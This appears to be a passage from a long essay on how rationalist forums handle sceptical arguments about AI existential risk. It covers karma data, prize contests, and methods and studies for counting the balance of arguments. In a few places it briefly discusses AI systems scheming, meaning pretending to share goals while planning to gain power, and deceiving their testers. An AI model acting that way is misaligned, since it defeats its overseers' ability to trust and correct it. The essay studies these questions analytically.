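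### How users receive sceptical posts

If LessWrong's voters simply disliked scepticism, well-known sceptical posts should have low scores. Those of Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who has criticised several standard arguments for AI risk, mostly don't. These were their scores in April 2025:

| Post | Published | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky" | March 2023 | 359 | 233 |
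| Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn | April 2023 | 206 | 65 |
| Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom | February 2024 | 101 | 188 |
| Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI: inner alignment | August 2022 | 81 | 15 |

"My Objections", a long reply to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky, has the highest score of any post on Pope's list, well above the 255 for "The shard theory of human values", a constructive piece. So LessWrong's users don't reliably vote down or ignore criticism, even of the site's founder. This doesn't show that they treat both sides equally, because a sceptical post that got little attention wouldn't be well known. Pope was also an established member who wrote in the forum's own style, and an outsider with the same objections might have done worse.

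The scores don't show how people responded, either. Yudkowsky first commented that "My Objections" was rather long, and asked Pope to name its strongest part. Several readers were angry at what they saw as a brush-off. Others pointed out that Yudkowsky had already debated critics at length and couldn't answer everybody. Yudkowsky also found it odd that Pope had responded to an unscripted podcast for a general audience, and suggested that Pope instead respond to an item from "A List of Lethalities", a written list of reasons to expect disaster.

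Pope had already taken up one of the listed items in an August 2022 post on evolution. In seven months, that post attracted less than 5% as many comments as the reply to the podcast got in a day. This is only one pair of posts, but it suggests that a dispute with a famous person attracts attention more readily than a careful answer to the written argument. The exchange did improve the criticism. After Yudkowsky said that Pope had misunderstood a remark about whether current AI systems improve themselves, Pope added the correction to the reply and explained why the corrected argument still seemed wrong.

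*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) got a friendlier response. It criticised an argument that AI systems might scheme, which means pretending to share people's goals while planning to gain power. Roughly, this "counting argument" is that many different goals would give an AI a reason to scheme and only a narrow range would not, so training is likely to produce a schemer. Joe Carlsmith, whose report the post criticised, welcomed the challenge and thought that arguments about scheming had received far too little direct attention. Another commenter agreed that the strict version of the counting argument was very weak but disagreed with other parts of the post. The post scored 84 on the EA Forum, slightly less than on LessWrong.

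Critics often get a thorough rebuttal. Katja Grace, who also led the large survey of AI researchers, published a list of counterarguments to the basic case for AI risk. Jenner and Treutlein (2022) answered it point by point in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*. They held that existing work had already dealt with her objections, or that a slightly different version of the case would avoid them. Changing an argument to meet an objection is legitimate and is how arguments get better, but the critic then has to start again on the new version, and there are usually fewer critics than defenders. Sempere expected the same treatment, predicting that the AI safety community could easily spend a few weeks answering an essay that had taken a few days to write.

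Outside criticism can also reach forum readers together with a rebuttal. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a round-up on LessWrong, describes one critical post's arguments as "not new and well-answered" by the reasoning behind the book, though it praises the critic for setting out specific objections. Readers of the round-up learn an anti-risk argument and a pro-risk reply together, which is an efficient way to learn if the reply is good. But unless the critic responds, the exchange ends with the pro-risk argument.

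LessWrong's users disagree about whether the site rewards concern about AI more than skepticism. One anonymous commenter complained that people get much further on the site by promoting concern about AI than by dismissing it. Another replied that a post offering to bet against people who expected advanced AI soon had more than three times the karma of anything else posted that day. Both could be right, since a striking dissenting post can do very well even if agreeing is the safer way to build a reputation over several years.

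### Prizes for changing funders' minds

Two funders who took AI risk seriously have offered money for better arguments about it. In September 2022 Nick Beckstead announced a contest on behalf of the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Beckstead thought that others had not scrutinised the fund's assumptions enough, and that AI might be a "misguided sideshow" or deserve even more attention. The largest prizes were for analysis that moved the fund's own probabilities about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that could cheaply do any job a human can, by a set amount.

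| Question | Fund's estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from losing control of AGI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |

Entrants could win by arguing in either direction on the first two questions, but on paper the contest favored arguments for lower risk. Moving the fund's estimate from 15% to 7% meant dividing its odds of catastrophe by about 2.3, while moving it to 35% meant multiplying them by about 3.1. For the $1.5 million prize, the factors were about 5.7 for lowering the estimate and 17 for raising it. The contest also offered $200,000 each for the best standard critique of the fund's position and the best standard reference work.

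Sceptics might well have doubted that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI safety would admit to a mistake. Beckstead acknowledged this and arranged for a panel of superforecasters to review some of the entries and recommend extra awards. The contest was also meant to test the idea that experts could easily explain why worrying about AI was wrong but didn't bother to. That idea was never really tested, because FTX filed for bankruptcy and the fund's team resigned. Beckstead added a note that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid. *Future Fund Worldview Prize* (2022), the EA Forum's page on the contest, shows 255 points and 124 comments for the announcement. One 47-minute entry listed beneath it had 34 points and no comments.

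Open Philanthropy, another large funder of AI safety work, pre-announced its own contest that November. It accepted work posted after 23 September, the day of the Future Fund's announcement, so people who had written for the first contest could enter the second (Schukraft 2022, *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). When the contest opened, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) asked for essays on the probability of AGI by 2043 and the probability of an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. The questions were close to the Future Fund's, but the prizes were much smaller and did not depend on changing anyone's estimate by a fixed amount.

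This time Open Philanthropy paid the prize money, dividing $225,000 among six winners from 135 submissions (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Pope won $50,000 for the April 2023 post on evolution, and another $50,000 went to an essay arguing that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Smaller prizes went to essays with titles such as "Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default" and "Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe". Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for the 2022 study in which superforecasters gave such low estimates, and called the study the best recent challenge to its views on AI.

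Some readers took the list of winners as a sign that Open Philanthropy had become less worried, and one was very upset. The organiser replied that the entries had not moved the judges' views much overall. The judges had been looking for the best challenges to their position, so the winners were naturally more sceptical than the judges. Schukraft had also warned that the judges did not endorse every argument, and sometimes rewarded a clear case for a conclusion they rejected. The announcement doesn't list which arguments the judges found convincing, so readers can't learn much from the result about which objections are strong.

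The contest therefore seems to have added anti-risk arguments to the pool without much changing the minds of the people who paid for them. The arguments may not have been good enough, or the judges may have seen most of them before or been hard to persuade. It is also unclear how many people read the results. The advance notice of the contest had 291 points on the EA Forum, and Schukraft's announcement of the winners had 66. Some of the difference presumably reflects the appeal of prize money, but one commenter feared that all the work by entrants and judges would be wasted because nobody would know what to do with it.

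### Arguments too dangerous to publish

People withhold some arguments because posting them would be dangerous, and these are mostly arguments that the risk is high. Suppose someone works out that building an AI capable of killing everyone is much easier than experts think, and that only three technical problems remain. The most convincing way to show this would be to describe the problems and how to solve them. A careful person wouldn't post that, because it would help somebody build the AI. Arguments that AGI is a long way off rarely have to be withheld for this reason.

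Under its prize rules, the Future Fund would not reward an analysis that it believed was harmful to publish, however good the analysis was, and Beckstead asked entrants not to post very concrete proposals for building AGI. Entrants could send a dangerous analysis privately to the fund's staff, but forum readers wouldn't see it. Regular members who work in AI safety may likewise hear arguments in conversation that never appear on the site, so some of their high risk estimates could rest on arguments that other forum readers can't check.

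Readers can't easily tell how much is missing. The filter should affect arguments about how soon dangerous AI will arrive more than arguments about whether it would be hostile, because arguments about hostility are usually too abstract to help anyone build anything. Secrecy may also remove some reassuring evidence, such as a safety method that a company can't describe without revealing how it trains its models. And people can easily claim that stronger arguments exist but are too dangerous to share, whether or not this is true.

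### Sceptical work outside the forums

Sempere's complaint that nobody was putting comparable effort into the other side is less accurate than it was in 2023. In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They treat AI as a transformative technology like electricity or the internet, and reject the picture of it as something like a separate, superintelligent species. The response surprised Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), who called the essay the most influential thing either of them had done in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They renamed their newsletter after the essay and planned a book for 2027.

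In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a non-profit research group called the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). Its founders chart views about AI on two axes, one for how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and one for how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects, such as regulation and the slow pace of organisational change. The founders want to take both seriously and think few others do. They also observe that some of the AI industry's strongest critics share the industry's belief that a superintelligence would overcome those obstacles.

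That is a much more serious challenge to the forums' usual arguments than a claim that AI doesn't work. It is also hard to classify as pro-risk or anti-risk. If people and institutions slow everything down, a sudden catastrophe is less likely. But Kapoor and colleagues also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available, which could make misuse more likely. They plan regular tests of whether AI can automate AI research, partly to get early warnings. In the first test, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. If later agents succeed, the same research programme will produce pro-risk evidence.

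Other outside criticism has less bearing on risk estimates. Sinha (2026) argues in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, on the website Tech Policy Press, that the language of rogue superintelligence distorts people's understanding of AI and derails law-making. Other critics often object that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing. This objection concerns what people should talk about, not what will happen, so someone could accept it completely and still have a p(doom) of 30%. A forum reader whose estimate doesn't change after reading such articles isn't necessarily being closed-minded.

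Sceptical work published elsewhere reaches a forum if somebody shares it there. A reader who liked the essay by Barnett and colleagues appears to have posted it to the EA Forum, and round-ups on LessWrong cover some of the rest, with replies. The Future Fund was more systematic and promised to cross-post any contest entry published on another site. Without a policy like that, the sceptical arguments forum members see depend on what other members think is worth sharing.

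Members can also read other sites, and the forums' karma scores don't show how many do. LessWrong could get a better idea by using its user survey to ask people whether they have read *AI as Normal Technology*, and then to have them pick its main claims from a list that includes some common misreadings. The second question might matter more, because Narayanan and Kapoor warn that it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another.

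## Measuring the balance of arguments on a forum

Karma totals show how users received a few well-known sceptical posts, but finding out whether a forum circulates mostly pro-risk arguments requires counting the arguments. A researcher must choose which posts and comments to sample, whether to count posts or arguments, who judges which side each one supports, and whether to give some more weight than others. Each choice can change the result, and some can change which side appears to have more arguments.

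### Three answers from the same 100 posts

Suppose a researcher collects 100 posts about AI risk, each making one argument, and finds that 70 are pro-risk and 30 are anti-risk. Many of the posts repeat each other, and merging the repeats leaves 14 distinct pro-risk arguments and 10 anti-risk ones. A survey of members shows that a typical reader already knew 11 of the 14 pro-risk arguments but only 4 of the 10 anti-risk ones.

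| What the researcher counts | Pro-risk | Anti-risk | Share pro-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Distinct arguments | 14 | 10 | 58% |
| Distinct arguments new to a typical reader | 3 | 6 | 33% |

The share of posts on each side shows what someone browsing the forum would see. It matters if repetition persuades people, or if they treat the number of posts expressing worry as a sign of what the group believes. The share of distinct arguments on each side describes the argument pool, and only this figure is directly relevant to the novelty account.

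If the typical reader read everything, they would go from knowing 11 pro-risk and four anti-risk arguments to knowing 14 and 10. The pro-risk share would fall from 73% to 58%, and the pro-risk lead from seven arguments to four. Their risk estimate should therefore fall whether they judge by the share or the lead, even though 70% of the posts are pro-risk.

A newcomer who had heard none of the arguments would learn 14 pro-risk and 10 anti-risk ones, a pro-risk lead of four. The same 100 posts could therefore make newcomers more worried and regulars less worried. Researchers should probably report the two groups separately, since an average over both might not describe anyone in either group.

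### Readership, votes and strength

The 33% figure assumes that the reader opens every post. Suppose instead that 40% of members read each of the three unfamiliar pro-risk arguments, which are in popular posts, while only 15% read each of the six unfamiliar anti-risk ones. The average member then learns 1.2 new pro-risk arguments and 0.9 new anti-risk ones, so 57% of the new arguments are pro-risk. A forum's operators could do this calculation from their records of who opened which post. Outsiders can usually see only karma and the number of comments, which are a rough guide to readership.

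Votes are an even rougher guide to persuasion. Change My View, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, measures persuasion more directly by letting users mark replies that changed their view. Na and DeDeo (2022), in *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild*, analysed 5.8 million replies there, of which roughly 1% had the mark. They also analysed 708,807 replies on LessWrong, but had to use votes because the site has no such mark. A button that let LessWrong's users record that a post had raised or lowered their risk estimate would give researchers a much better measure of persuasion.

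Counting arguments also treats strong and weak ones alike. Suppose each of the three unfamiliar pro-risk arguments should double a reader's odds of catastrophe, and each of the six unfamiliar anti-risk ones should cut the odds by 20%. Together they multiply the odds by 2³ × 0.8⁶, or about 2.1. A reader who started at 10% should end at about 19%, although two-thirds of the new arguments were anti-risk. But people have to estimate those strengths, and they tend to rate arguments for their own side as more persuasive, as participants did in the German energy experiment.

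Researchers could instead measure how each argument changes its readers' risk estimates. The before-and-after polls in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* came close to this. Katja Grace and Nathan Young ran the polls and were curious whether the arguments they found least compelling would also fail to persuade the American public. The first poll suggested that an argument for danger can lower readers' estimates. A count based on effects would classify such an argument as anti-risk, even though it argues for danger.

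### Choosing posts and comments

A researcher might start with every post tagged "AI risk". This is convenient, but it leaves out posts whose writers assume, without saying so, that AI will go well. Someone who writes about saving for retirement in 2060 assumes that people will be around to retire, but nobody would tag the post as being about AI.

Leaving out comments is probably a bigger problem. In Na and DeDeo's data, LessWrong had about 27 replies for every post. If sceptics tend to respond in comments rather than in posts, a count of posts will miss most of their objections. Comments are harder to classify, though, because a short one may make sense only as part of a thread. The researcher also has to remove duplicates, since every Alignment Forum post also appears on LessWrong.

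With 100 posts chosen at random, a result of 70% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, which falls to about 4.5 points with 400 posts. The number of distinct arguments found also depends on how many posts someone reads, because reading more posts turns up more rare arguments. In the example, the researcher read 70 pro-risk posts and only 30 anti-risk ones, so they had more chances to find different arguments on the pro-risk side.

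Suppose four popular arguments account for 60 of the 70 pro-risk posts, and ten others appear once each. A random 30 of those posts would almost certainly include all four popular arguments and, on average, about 4.3 of the rare ones. That is roughly eight distinct pro-risk arguments, compared with 10 in the 30 anti-risk posts. Ecologists have the same problem when they compare the number of species at two sites, and they often solve it by comparing samples of equal size, a method called rarefaction. The full count of 14 to 10 is still the right one for someone who reads every post, but the equal samples show that this forum's anti-risk writers repeat each other less.

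### Deciding which side an argument is on

Whether an argument supports a higher or lower risk estimate doesn't depend on its author's attitude. A very worried safety researcher might report that a new method reliably catches AI systems lying to their testers, which gives anyone who accepts the result a reason to lower their estimate. A critic who mocks chatbots for ignoring instructions may give readers a reason to raise theirs. Much of the Alignment Forum is technical work, so classifying its posts by how worried their authors are could give a very misleading count of the arguments on each side.

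Coders (the people who classify the posts) also have to agree on which outcome they are considering. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that writers on both sides use terms such as "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" risk interchangeably. An argument that AI will help terrorists make biological weapons might greatly raise someone's estimate of the chance of an attack that kills a million people, but barely change their estimate of the chance of extinction. Two careful coders could classify that argument differently because they had different outcomes in mind.

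Many posts assume that AI is dangerous without arguing for it. Someone who proposes a way to detect deception in AI systems usually assumes that they might deceive people, and the post gives a reader who doubts this no reason to change their mind. If 40 of the 70 pro-risk posts in the example were like this, only 30 would contain a pro-risk argument, and leaving out the other 40 would lower the pro-risk share from 70% to 50%. The researcher should count those 40 separately rather than discard them, because readers learn from them what the regulars believe, which is what matters for social comparison.

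Presupposing a claim is often hard to distinguish from arguing for it, because people leave out steps that seem obvious to them. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed what guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast said about the effects of AI. The arguments for 76% of the guests' conclusions relied on at least one unstated premise. A coder has to fill in such premises before judging the argument, and coders with different views may fill them in differently.

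Coders' own views can also affect the count less obviously, through how finely they divide the arguments. Someone who has read LessWrong for years might distinguish four versions of the argument that AI systems would resist being switched off, but group every doubt about timing under a single heading such as "AGI is far away". A sceptical engineer might do the reverse. In the example, splitting three of the 14 pro-risk arguments in two and merging the 10 anti-risk arguments into seven would raise the pro-risk share from 58% to 71%, even if every argument were correctly classified as pro-risk or anti-risk.

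It would help to use coders from both sides, hide the authors' names and karma from them, and settle the rules for merging arguments before anyone counts. Researchers usually check coders by measuring how often they agree, and correct for chance with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two coders each call 70% of posts pro-risk, they would agree on 58% of posts by chance (0.7² + 0.3²). If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which indicates much weaker agreement than the 80% figure suggests. Even a high kappa doesn't rule out bias, because two coders with the same blind spot will agree with each other.

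Random mistakes can also skew the count. If coders misread 15% of the posts on each side, they would report 64 pro-risk posts in the example instead of 70, because there are more pro-risk posts to misread. If they misread 5% of the pro-risk posts and 25% of the anti-risk posts, they would report 74.

### What studies of AI debates have counted

Researchers used a computer program to sort 884 LessWrong posts about AI risk and alignment into those about "abstract" risks, such as a superintelligence with its own goals, and those about "tangible" ones, such as criminals using chatbots to write malware. The posts came from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The share about tangible risks rose from 28.5% to 39.5% after the release. The categories don't show whether a post argued that the danger was large or small, so the result could be the same whether 5% or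 50% of the posts argued that it was small.

The program's method would also be unsuitable for measuring direction. It compared each post with 32 example sentences for each category and chose the category whose sentences were more similar. One of the sentences described tiny robots turning everything on Earth into paperclips. A post explaining why this could never happen would use many of the same words, so the program would probably classify it as being about abstract risk.

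The checks on the program give an idea of how hard such classification is. Three people independently classified 40 of the posts. On average, pairs agreed on about 80% of the posts, with a three-coder kappa of about 0.62. The program matched the answer the three settled on after discussion for 34 of the 40. With so few posts, its true accuracy could plausibly be between about 71% and 93%. Half of its mistakes were on posts where its confidence was very low, which suggests that many posts don't fit a single category. Classifying arguments by direction would presumably have the same problem, since long posts often concede points to the other side.

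In November 2025, two participants in a fellowship on using AI to improve human reasoning published a wider analysis that included social media. One of them started from about 50 hand-picked Twitter accounts, followed the links between accounts, and had an AI model summarise the views of about 740 people. These people fell into five groups, from those who expect superintelligence to kill everyone to those who doubt that current methods will lead to AGI. This is a useful map of positions, but it doesn't show how many arguments each side has, and starting from a different 50 accounts might have produced a different map.

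The other participant compared Bluesky, whose users lean left, with Truth Social, whose users lean right. GPT-5 extracted about 34,000 claims from 10,000 posts on each site and judged how positive each claim was about AI. On Bluesky 64% of claims were very negative, compared with 15% on Truth Social. But Bluesky's users mostly dismissed AI as hype and ridiculed concerns about AI safety, while some Truth Social users took superintelligence seriously. Hostility to AI is therefore a poor measure of whether an argument is for higher or lower risk. GPT-5 also sometimes missed jokes and sarcasm, and cited a post as evidence for the opposite of what its writer meant.

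Na and DeDeo's study doesn't measure which side an argument supports either. They sorted arguments by form, using groups of words that tend to occur together, and found six patterns, such as arguments from definitions, from probability and from personal experience. Personal experience was the most common pattern on both Reddit and LessWrong. Any of the six can support either side, so the arguments on a forum could vary widely in form and still all support the same conclusion.

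Of these studies, only the one by Koçak and colleagues comes close to measuring direction. They used three language models to extract arguments from 491 podcast episodes released between 2018 and early 2026 (two others were unavailable). Two models worked independently, and the third compared their answers and made the final decision. The models also labelled each conclusion as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral. On existential risk, 106 of the guests' conclusions were pessimistic, 87 were optimistic and 16 were neutral.

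Koçak and colleagues then grouped the arguments by mechanism, meaning the causal story that leads to the conclusion. One pessimistic mechanism is that AI systems improve themselves until people can't control them. An optimistic one is that AI lacks the drive to dominate because people design it and evolution doesn't. Leaving out the neutral conclusions, the balance depends on what one counts:

| What one counts | Pessimistic | Optimistic | Share pessimistic |
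|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusions | 106 | 87 | 55% |
| Arguments listed under a mechanism | 115 | 101 | 53% |
| Distinct mechanisms | 32 | 38 | 46% |

Counting mechanisms instead of arguments reverses the majority, much as it did in the invented example. Pessimists made more arguments but relied on fewer mechanisms, and 14 of their arguments were versions of the same one, that a misaligned superintelligence would eliminate humanity. The reversal holds even without the mechanisms that appear in only one argument. That leaves 19 pessimistic mechanisms and 22 optimistic ones, so the pessimistic share is still 46%.

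The optimistic and pessimistic labels do not exactly match anti-risk and pro-risk, however. One optimistic mechanism is that extinction by AI would be less bad, from a cosmic point of view, than extinction by a pathogen. One pessimistic mechanism is that extinction would be terrible because it would end all consciousness. Neither changes the probability of a catastrophe. The models also put very similar arguments on opposite sides. The claim that the real danger is AI worsening existing social and economic harms counts as optimistic, while the claim that talk of a superintelligent uprising obscures the harm AI does today counts as pessimistic.

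The number of arguments found in a text also depends on who or what extracts them. In November 2025 the models extracted 109 arguments from summaries of 30 speakers' remarks. In June 2026 an improved version extracted 200 from the same summaries. Two doctoral students checked the newer set and accepted 196 of the 200 without reservation, so the higher figure does not appear to be padded. One of them had listed some conclusions separately that the models had merged into larger ones, and thought that two human readers might easily differ in the same way. The students checked whether the models had extracted the arguments properly, which would not reveal mistakes in labelling the arguments optimistic or pessimistic.

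Fridman also chooses the guests. If the podcast had invited three more people like Yudkowsky and three fewer like LeCun, the count would have changed even if the wider debate had not. The results therefore can't be used to estimate the balance of arguments on LessWrong, but a researcher could apply much the same method to forum posts after testing the instructions on a sample.

### Lists of arguments

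A researcher could start from a ready-made list of arguments and check how often each one appears, instead of extracting arguments from posts. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) summarizes each argument and gives some counterarguments. The ten include the arguments that AI systems will pursue goals people don't share and that they will be too fast for people to control, as well as the argument from expert opinion.

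Counting the arguments on each side doesn't measure balance. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* contains ten, but the version on the organisation's wiki warns that the arguments often describe the same scenario or use the same evidence, and that people may reasonably disagree about which ones are equivalent. An AI researcher who doesn't usually post on LessWrong replied with *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*. Combining the two lists would give ten arguments on each side, but only because the second writer matched the number in the first list.

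The list also depends on who compiles it. One LessWrong commenter thought the selected counterarguments were consistently weak, as if Grace and Young hadn't talked to good critics. Another was worried about AI but felt that none of the ten arguments explained why, and concluded that the list wasn't finished. So the list may be missing arguments on both sides. In her earlier and much fuller sceptical list, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace separates counterarguments from "gaps", steps in the case for danger that nobody she had read had filled in. A gap is hard to code because it gives readers a reason to be less confident in the case for danger, but may disappear as soon as someone writes the missing step.

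Whether a counterargument weakens an argument can also depend on the reader. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, as posted on the EA Forum, includes the objection that its first argument seems to apply equally to groups of people such as corporations, so its supporters need to explain why corporations aren't an existential risk. A reader who is sure that corporations are harmless will take this as a reason to doubt the argument. But the objection has no force for one commenter, who replied that some corporations obviously could pose an existential risk if nobody kept them in check.

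Swoboda and colleagues compiled their arguments from newspapers, blogs and interviews, because they believe sceptics have had plenty of attention in the media but very little in academic journals. They write that hardly any scholarly publications develop a rigorous case against worrying about existential risk from AI, and name a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon as an exception. They don't say how they searched or how many papers they found on each side, so their claim is an informed impression, not a measurement. If they are right, someone counting journal articles could get the opposite result from someone counting opinion columns, and a list of arguments drawn from academic papers would leave out much of what sceptics say.

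Swoboda and colleagues set out three popular arguments as numbered premises and tested each step. One, which they call the Distraction Argument, is that talk of existential risk distracts from present harm. They found no evidence for its premise that such talk has caused the growth in hype and investment, and thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation. But even a sound version of the argument would not change a reader's risk estimate. If popular criticism consists largely of such arguments, a coder who counts them all as anti-risk will overstate how much sceptical material bears on the probability of catastrophe.

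### Finding out what people already know

Measuring novelty requires asking people which arguments they have heard. Field's survey of AI experts shows how to do this outside the forums. Field asked participants to rate their knowledge of eight terms on a five-point scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". Four were safety terms from reviews of the safety literature, and four were machine-learning terms from university courses.

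| Safety term | Share who had at most heard of it |
|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than people) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (having AI pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed) | 77% |

How many people would find an argument new depends on how familiar with it they must be before it no longer counts as new. Field's summary gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but the detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well and about another 16% knew a little about it. An article about instrumental convergence would be new to almost four in five if people had to know the concept at least fairly well, but only to those who had never heard the term if having heard it were enough.

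Familiarity with terms is also an imperfect measure of familiarity with arguments. Of the four terms, only instrumental convergence is clearly a pro-risk argument, since scalable oversight is a family of methods and coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal. People may also know an argument without knowing its name. Most of the experts were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI systems. A better questionnaire would state each argument in a plain sentence and ask whether the person had come across it.

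Field's survey measured how well people knew ideas from the safety literature, but for sceptical arguments it measured only agreement. Field based nine statements on common objections from interviews with 42 AI experts, though some of the statements favoured concern about safety. Before reading anything, 42% of participants agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and 35% agreed that people could always turn off an AI system that behaved badly. Safety researchers rated their agreement with the second statement at 1.3 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.9 among academics. The safety researchers had probably heard the argument and rejected it, but their answers can't confirm this, because someone who had never thought about an off switch might also disagree.

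A survey of forum members could close this gap by asking about both sides in the same way. It could list 12 pro-risk arguments and 12 anti-risk ones, then ask members which they had heard before and how convincing they found each. The same questions could go to people who had published at a machine-learning conference. If forum members had heard 11 of the pro-risk arguments and five of the anti-risk ones, while the conference authors had heard four and nine, each group would know arguments that the other had not heard. Surveying the same people again later would show whether they had learned those arguments.

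Field also randomly assigned participants to read one of four texts, including an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell about alignment and a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Their concern rose slightly after reading, but the differences were too small to show that any text had an effect. Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, or about 22 per text if they were evenly divided, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Comparing people who already knew the argument in their text with people who didn't would have needed a much larger sample.

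People who answer such surveys may not be typical. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% responded. Wording can also put off one side. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the larger AI Impacts survey because many of its questions seemed to be written from the perspective of people who expect AI to cause doom. A questionnaire that opened with 12 arguments for danger might lose sceptics in the same way, and the researcher would then underestimate how well people know the sceptical arguments. Mixing arguments from both sides in random order should reduce this problem.

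### The missing baseline

Even a perfect count would be hard to interpret, because nobody knows what the balance ought to be. If AI is very dangerous, good pro-risk arguments should outnumber good anti-risk ones, and an equal number on each side would be a sign that something was wrong. A 50% split is the right baseline only if the evidence happens to be evenly divided.

The difficulty is easy to state with odds. Let g be the ratio of good pro-risk arguments to good anti-risk ones among all those that people could discover. Let k be how much more easily a pro-risk argument reaches the forum than an equally good anti-risk one, for any of the reasons that make a forum's stock one-sided. The ratio that a researcher observes is then

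observed ratio = g × k.

In the invented example, the observed ratio of distinct arguments is 14 to 10, or 1.4. If k is 1, the forum has no bias, g is 1.4, and 58% of the good arguments are pro-risk. If k is 2, g is 0.7 and 41% are pro-risk. If k is one half, because the forum is biased against pro-risk arguments, g is 2.8 and 74% are pro-risk. The observed ratio depends on both g and k, so it fits all three cases equally well. Collecting more posts would make the 1.4 more precise but wouldn't help separate g from k.

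Comparing forums doesn't solve this. If LessWrong had a ratio of 1.4 and a machine-learning conference had a ratio of 0.5, the difference would show that at least one filtered its arguments or that the two drew on different evidence, but not which was closer to the truth.

A researcher could learn something about k from old disputes that events have since settled, such as whether AI would be able to do a certain task by a certain year. They could count the arguments that forum members made on each side at the time and check which side was right. If the side that expected faster progress had just as large a share of the arguments in the disputes it lost as in those it won, the balance of arguments gave readers no evidence about the answer. But most disputes that events can settle are about how quickly AI improves, and a forum might handle those well and still be lopsided about whether advanced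 AI would be dangerous.

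## What happens when concerned and sceptical groups exchange arguments

If concerned and sceptical people disagree about AI risk mainly because they know different arguments, sharing those arguments should bring their views closer together. Suppose there are six pro-risk and six anti-risk arguments. The concerned group knows all six pro-risk arguments and two of the anti-risk ones, and the reverse is true of the sceptics. Each group therefore knows four more arguments for its own side than for the other. After a full exchange, everyone knows all twelve, and that imbalance is gone. Psychologists found strong convergence among students in the 1970s, but two studies of AI risk in 2022 and 2023 found very little.

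### Opposed subgroups in the laboratory

In most group polarization experiments, persuasive-arguments theory and social comparison predict the same shift, because most members start on the same side. Vinokur and Burnstein looked for a case where the predictions differ. In the two experiments in *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* (1978), they divided 455 undergraduates into groups of two similar-sized subgroups, one on each side of an issue.

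If people shift because they hear new arguments, the gap between the subgroups should shrink, since each side probably knows arguments that the other has never heard. Social comparison theory predicts a wider gap. If supporters of a proposal compare themselves with other supporters and want to go a little further than average in the direction their side approves of, they will become more supportive. Opponents will become more opposed for the same reason.

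The gap between supporters and opponents shrank greatly. The overall averages also moved further in the direction they already leaned, but by much less. Both can happen at once if, for example, supporters move from +4 to +2.5 and opponents from −2 to +0.5. The gap then falls from 6 to 2 while the average rises from 1 to 1.5.

This is good evidence against one version of social comparison, but the theory's prediction depends on whom people compare themselves with. If the students saw everyone in the room as one group, adjusting to its norm would also have brought them together. The students converged less on more popular topics, which favours persuasive-arguments theory because people have probably already heard most of the arguments on a popular topic. AI risk is a very popular topic on LessWrong, so its regular users might converge less with sceptics than the students did with each other.

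### Paying people to persuade each other

The superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk from AI come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts in areas such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risk. They made forecasts, wrote their reasons and then revised both in teams over four stages.

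Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to pay a prize for accuracy, so the organisers also asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and rewarded the closest predictions. They gave further prizes for good written reasons. Participants could therefore earn money by persuading others without changing their own estimates.

The groups' final estimates were far apart. According to the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar, the median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, compared with 12% among AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reported that few people had changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger et al. (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, called the groups' failure to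 converge their most puzzling scientific question.

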